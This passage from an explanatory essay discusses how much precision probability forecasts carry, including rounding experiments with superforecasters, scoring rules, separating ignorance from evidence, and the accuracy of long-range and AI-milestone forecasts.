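Other readers worried about how listeners would react to precise numbers. One thought a man in a pub who heard "12.4%" would assume the speaker was an expert on Sudan. Another wondered whether people would fixate on the 12% and ignore the rest. Lewis replied that people will fixate on whatever number they hear, so it might as well be the best one. But he accepted that "roughly 10%" would mislead some listeners less, and that nobody needs a margin of error on an estimate of when a friend will be back from town.

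In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes reporting ignorance separately from the evidence for and against an outcome. A six-sided die might have one side with a star, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, the evidence against is 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance. Someone who had to name a probability might say 1/3, based on the sides she has seen. Similarly, an expert who gives AI catastrophe a 25% chance may have strong evidence that it is unlikely, or almost no evidence at all. Lohn recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is both for and against.

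This gives policymakers a clearer warning than 25% alone, but it is hard to see how anyone could check whether an expert's stated ignorance was accurate. Lewis's version is easier to test, because if he says his estimate would move by 6 points after five more hours, he can spend the five hours and see how far it moves.

### How fine is a forecaster's judgement?

To estimate how much precision was informative for each person, Friedman and colleagues rounded that person's forecasts to two bins, then three, and so on, until rounding no longer made the scores detectably worse. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins. People who were more accurate, answered more questions, had the hour of training or worked in a team reached more bins. Education, numeracy and thinking style made no clear difference once the analysis allowed for accuracy. The researchers also applied the same test to each question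 and found an average of 6.1 bins, with more than seven for 42% of questions.

This test can miss a real loss if the loss is small. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that people who make more forecasts will seem to have finer judgement even if they don't, because they give the test more data. Lewis thinks this limitation also explains why some research found that ordinary forecasters lost nothing from rounding to the nearest 10%. He doubts that anyone thinks in a fixed set of bins. Someone torn between 10% and 15% but leaning towards 10% can sensibly say 12%.

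A calibration check won't reveal the loss from rounding. If a forecaster gives 80% to a set of events, half with a 70% chance and half with a 90% chance, she is well calibrated. But forecasting 70% and 90% for the two groups would improve her Brier score by 0.01. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains that the score can be divided into unavoidable uncertainty, the accuracy of each bin, and "resolution", which finer bins can improve.

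Another approach is to add random noise to the forecasts and measure how much makes the scores clearly worse. Rounding can improve a forecast by luck, as when 76% becomes 80% and the event happens, and in a small sample this can hide the loss of accuracy. With random noise, this luck averages out over many repetitions. Adding the noise to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), makes sense because moving from 95% to 99% changes the odds much more than moving from 51% to 55%. Such noise always makes the expected logarithmic score worse, but it can sometimes improve the Brier score of a bad forecast.

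None of these methods works on a single forecast. If Ned says the chance of drawing a red ball is 33% because he counted 33 red balls among 100, and Ola says 33% because it feels right, they will get the same score when someone draws a ball. It would take a long series of forecasts to show that only Ned has grounds for such precision.

### From 76 days to several decades

Friedman and colleagues say that their data can't show how precision affects accuracy over several years. Rounding already did less harm to accuracy in the group of forecasts that looked furthest ahead, and that group began at only 83 days in the earlier version. The volunteers also had a kind of practice that nobody can get with forecasts for 2060, because they could follow the news, revise their forecasts and learn from their mistakes within months.

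Rounding may matter less in forecasts that look decades ahead, because other errors are so much larger. If a forecaster's probabilities for 2050 are typically 20 percentage points away from what the best available evidence supports, that error adds about 0.04 to her expected Brier score, while rounding to the nearest 10% adds less than 0.001. Someone collecting forecasts would gain much more by improving the forecaster's reasoning than by keeping the second digit of her probabilities, except near 0% and 100%, where a few points can change the odds several times over.

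Errors in forecasts of AI milestones also tend to be correlated. The 2022 tournament on existential risk included four AI benchmarks that now have results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. Rounding that forecast to 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven bins, would have improved its logarithmic score from −3.8 to −2.6, though 7% would still have been a bad forecast.

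The tournament also showed no relationship between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their views on long-term risks. So although superforecasters can use about eleven bins on geopolitical questions, we can't infer from that whose forecasts for 2100 are precise enough to justify even two bins.

Some long-range forecasts contain useful information. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster on subjects where expertise hadn't helped with shorter-range forecasts. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that seldom change, so their results may not apply to AI.

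Better evidence will take time because, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out, a proper experiment on such forecasts takes at least ten years to produce results. Many of the old forecasts it considered instead were too imprecise to assess. Researchers in 2050 could round a 12% recorded today and measure how much accuracy that loses, but they couldn't recover the 12% if the forecaster had written only "unlikely".
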